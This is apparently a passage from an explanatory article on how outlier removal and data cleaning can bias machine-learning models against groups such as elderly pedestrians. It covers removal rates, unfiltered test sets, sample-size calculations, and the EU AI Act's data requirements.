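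A rule fixed in advance can still cause bias. André (2022) argued in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis* that researchers should apply one cutoff to all the data, because separate cutoffs for each experimental group produce too many false positives. Karch (2024) replied in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed* that a shared cutoff distorts real differences. In one of Karch's simulations, two groups with the same spread differed by 0.8 standard deviations. A shared cutoff at two standard deviations shrank the estimated difference by 18%, because it removed mostly low values from the lower group and mostly high values from the higher one. The 95% confidence interval contained the true difference only 56% of the time.

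The shared cutoff in the walking-speed example similarly deleted most of the elderly people. Separate cutoffs at two standard deviations would have kept about 95% of each age group, but the makers would have needed to know people's ages. *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a commentary on André, also supports separate cutoffs where a shared one would worsen selection bias.

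Machine-learning developers can reasonably try several cutoffs, because they want a model that works and are not testing a hypothesis. But the best score among the cutoffs tends to be too high. Suppose ten cutoffs give equally good models, and chance moves each model's score by about 4 points. If these chance errors are independent, the best of the ten will look about 6 points better than it is. Developers should therefore choose the cutoff on one set of data and measure the final score on another. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) found that an existing benchmark of fairness methods broke this rule by choosing model settings according to their scores on the test set.

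Developers should also decide beforehand which groups and measures to compare, and how large a loss would make them abandon the removal. Otherwise they can define "elderly" as over 65 or over 75, whichever makes the results look better. The choice of measure matters because cleaning can narrow the gap between groups on one measure while widening it on another, as Guha and colleagues found.

### Looking at what the rule removed

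The removal rate for a group is

removal rate = examples removed from the group / all examples from the group

The two-deviation cut's rates, 92% for elderly people and 1.3% for everyone else, would have shown the makers the problem before they trained anything.

A higher removal rate for one group doesn't prove bias, because that group may have more faulty records. A filter can still be unsafe when the rates are equal. If it deletes 10% of each group, 18,000 of 20,000 records of adults remain, but the two records deleted from a group of 20 wheelchair users could be the only ones of people who travel backwards.

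Someone has to inspect a random sample of the removed examples. The most extreme examples are the most likely to be errors, so inspecting only those makes a filter look better than it is. Sampling each group separately also helps. If a filter removes 5,000 examples and 100 of them show elderly people, a random sample of 100 removed examples will include only two that show elderly people, on average. Mixing in some examples that the filter kept, without telling reviewers which they are, shows how often reviewers find fault with ordinary data.

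A clean sample gives only limited reassurance. If reviewers find no genuine cases among n removed examples, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, since

(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ 5%

With a sample of 100, the limit is 3%, or 150 genuine cases among the 5,000.

### Training each model several times

Two networks trained on the same data usually differ a little, because training starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order. If accuracy on a group varies between runs with a standard deviation s, and the developers train k models of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

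s × √(2/k)

With s = 3 points, this is 4.2 points for one run of each model and 1.1 points for 16 runs of each. Schelter and colleagues used 16 random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. They also found that tuning a model's settings often made its fairness results vary less. Developers should therefore tune both models with equal care, because otherwise a difference in settings could look like an effect of the removal.

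A third set of models, trained after deleting the same number of examples at random, separates the effect of having less data from the effect of which examples the filter removed. If accuracy on elderly pedestrians falls by 1 point after random deletion and by 6 after filtering, the filter's choice of examples accounts for about 5 of the 6 points. Influence estimates can help trace the drop in accuracy to particular examples, but they need many more training runs.

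### Why the test data must not pass through the filter

After the two-standard-deviation cut, the cautious car described earlier waits 9.5 seconds, which is meant to be long enough for all but the slowest 1% of people. Suppose the makers test it on another 1,000 people with the same mix of ages and speeds.

| Test data | People tested | Still in the road after 9.5 seconds | Elderly people among them |
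|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned by the same rule | 942 | 10 (1%) | 3 of 4 |
| Not cleaned | 1,000 | 59 (6%) | 49 of 50 |

The cleaned test gives exactly the 1% that the makers were aiming for. Splitting its results by age would hint at a problem, but four people are too few to measure it. The full error rate has two parts:

error rate = P(kept) × error rate on kept cases + P(removed) × error rate on removed cases

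The error rate across all cases, kept and removed, is 0.94 × 1% + 0.06 × 84% ≈ 6% here. A test set cleaned by the same rule measures only the 1% error rate on kept cases, however large the test set is.

Schelter and colleagues criticise the same mistake in fairness research. The benchmark they examined deleted incomplete records before its experiments, although a deployed system has to make decisions about people with incomplete records. In one set of US census data, 2,399 of 32,561 records had missing values, and native country was missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people.

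When the researchers filled in the missing values and kept the incomplete records, their models were more accurate on those records than on complete ones. They attribute this to the smaller share of high earners among the incomplete records (14%, compared with 24% among the complete ones), since low incomes were easier to predict. Keeping the records did not significantly change the ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Testing on unfiltered data can therefore show that a suspected harm is small.

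Unfiltered test data also contain errors. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and a model that has learned a systematic labelling mistake is marked correct when it repeats the mistake. People should check the test labels independently of the filter and correct any wrong ones instead of deleting the examples. Automatic repairs, such as filling in missing values, are acceptable if the deployed system will make them too, but the developers should calculate the replacement values from the training data alone.

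### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the test includes 50 scenes of elderly pedestrians and the model misses 10% of them. The standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50) ≈ 4.2 percentage points

The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

Now suppose the removal raises the true miss rate from 10% to 15%. To have an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

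n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680 scenes

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With only 50 scenes for each model, the chance of detecting the rise is about 12%. The miss rate would have to reach about a third before 50 scenes were likely to reveal it, so a finding of "no significant difference" would mean very little. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 scenes per model.

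If elderly people are 4% of pedestrians, finding 680 of them requires labelling about 17,000 pedestrians. The scenes also have to be independent, because 680 frames of the same ten people provide little more information than ten scenes would.

Testing both models on the same scenes can greatly reduce the number needed, because only the scenes on which they disagree help show which model misses more. Suppose both models miss the same 8% of scenes, only the model trained on filtered data misses another 7%, and only the other model misses another 2%. The miss rates are still 15% and 10%, but about 280 shared scenes are enough. The test would need more scenes if the models disagreed more often at the same miss rates.

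Extra training runs don't solve this problem. Testing sixteen models on the same 50 scenes gives a good estimate of performance on those scenes, but a poor one of performance on elderly pedestrians in general.

### When nobody recorded the group

Most datasets don't record whether a pedestrian is elderly or disabled. Developers can collect that information, but it may be sensitive. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets them use special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include health and ethnic origin but not age. Developers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, share none of it with outsiders, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

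Deleting the data protects people's privacy, but it can leave developers without group labels when they next change the filter. The conditions in Article 10 are also vague. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, explained that the European standards group he leads was not writing standards for them because they limit a permission and impose no general duty, and because the group did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

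Annotators can instead guess each person's group from a picture, but their mistakes make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a detector misses 15% of elderly people and 10% of others, and 4% of pedestrians are elderly. If annotators recognise 90% of the elderly people but also label 5% of the others as elderly, more than half of the people labelled elderly will be younger. The measured gap shrinks from 5 points to about 2, and detecting it takes several times as many scenes.

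Developers can also look for groups on which the model makes more errors. Schelter and colleagues describe Ann, a data scientist at an online retailer, whose model was less accurate for middle-aged women and for women who had not given their age. She checked the data and found that age was missing far more often for women than for men. Ann could make this comparison because her data recorded sex. Without such a record, developers can sort the errors into clusters of similar cases and ask people what each cluster has in common, or use a method such as Auto-D3M to suggest the groups.

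Searching this way will turn up false patterns. If someone checks 20 unrelated groups at the 5% level and none is really affected, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

so any group found this way needs a second test on new data. Nor can errors reveal a group that is missing from the test set altogether.

Targeted tests can cover such a group. Engineers could run the same simulated crossing twice, with the pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s and then at 0.85 m/s, and compare the car's behaviour. Any difference must come from the speed, since nothing else changes. Like a staged test with volunteers, this comparison can show that the car fails but not how often, and it covers only traits that somebody has thought of.

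### What have researchers tested?

When a check finds that a removal has disadvantaged a group, developers can restore the deleted examples or collect new ones. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers on making models fairer by changing their data. In 23 of them, researchers reduced the number or influence of examples they considered poor or likely to cause bias. Only six dealt with collecting new data, and none combined this with improving the existing data. The review therefore offers no evidence on whether removing errors and then collecting more examples from the groups that lost most would work better than doing either alone.

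Slice Tuner, one method in the review, divides a budget for new examples among different parts of the dataset. Deck and colleagues also suggest withholding some of the existing data to test whether more would help. For example, a developer could train on a quarter, half and all of the scenes with elderly pedestrians. If accuracy on this group is still rising when all the scenes are used, more scenes will probably raise it further.

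The review may have missed papers on worst-group accuracy that don't use its search terms, which combined words such as "AI", "data" and "fair". It also counts which methods researchers tried without measuring how often they worked. Deck and colleagues complain that most studies treat fairness as a secondary concern and test it in little depth. They also warn that broad categories can hide harm to people who belong to two groups, such as elderly members of ethnic minorities. Testing these combinations is worthwhile, but each one needs its own large sample.

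### Recording the removal

Others can repeat a check only if they know what was in the data before the removal. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, standard documents that describe how people made a dataset and what it contains. The makers also have to say whether they cleaned the data and whether they kept the raw version.

A useful datasheet would give the exact removal rule, the date the developers settled on it, the number of examples removed from each group, and what reviewers found in the sample. It should also give the results with the removed examples included, which Simmons and colleagues want psychologists to report whenever they exclude data. A datasheet can only help people look for bias, and "we removed outliers" is too vague to do that. The raw data matter most, because without them nobody can retrain the model with the examples put back.

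### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose and, "to the best extent possible", "free of errors and complete". Developers must examine the data for "possible biases" that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they find. They must also properly manage how the data is prepared, including how it is cleaned.

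Article 10's aims of representative data and error-free data can conflict. The two-deviation cut on walking speeds would remove most serious sensor faults, but it would also make the data much less representative of elderly people. Dropping incomplete records has a similar effect when one group has more of them. Article 10 doesn't rank the aims, and its words "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" leave room for judgement. Developers can often satisfy both aims by correcting a record instead of deleting it. Where they can't, the duty to examine possible biases is a strong reason to compare removal rates by group.

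The requirements also cover test data, so a developer who removes nearly all the slow walkers from the test set as well as the training set may be violating them in both.

Article 10 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the regulation that added Article 4a postponed it, largely because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by then, covering quality management. Article 4a already applies, so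 developers can use sensitive data to look for bias before Article 10 takes effect.

Article 10 will not bind carmakers directly, even in 2028, because cars come under separate EU laws on vehicle approval. According to the 2026 regulation, corresponding requirements are expected to be added to those laws "in due course", but it gives no date.
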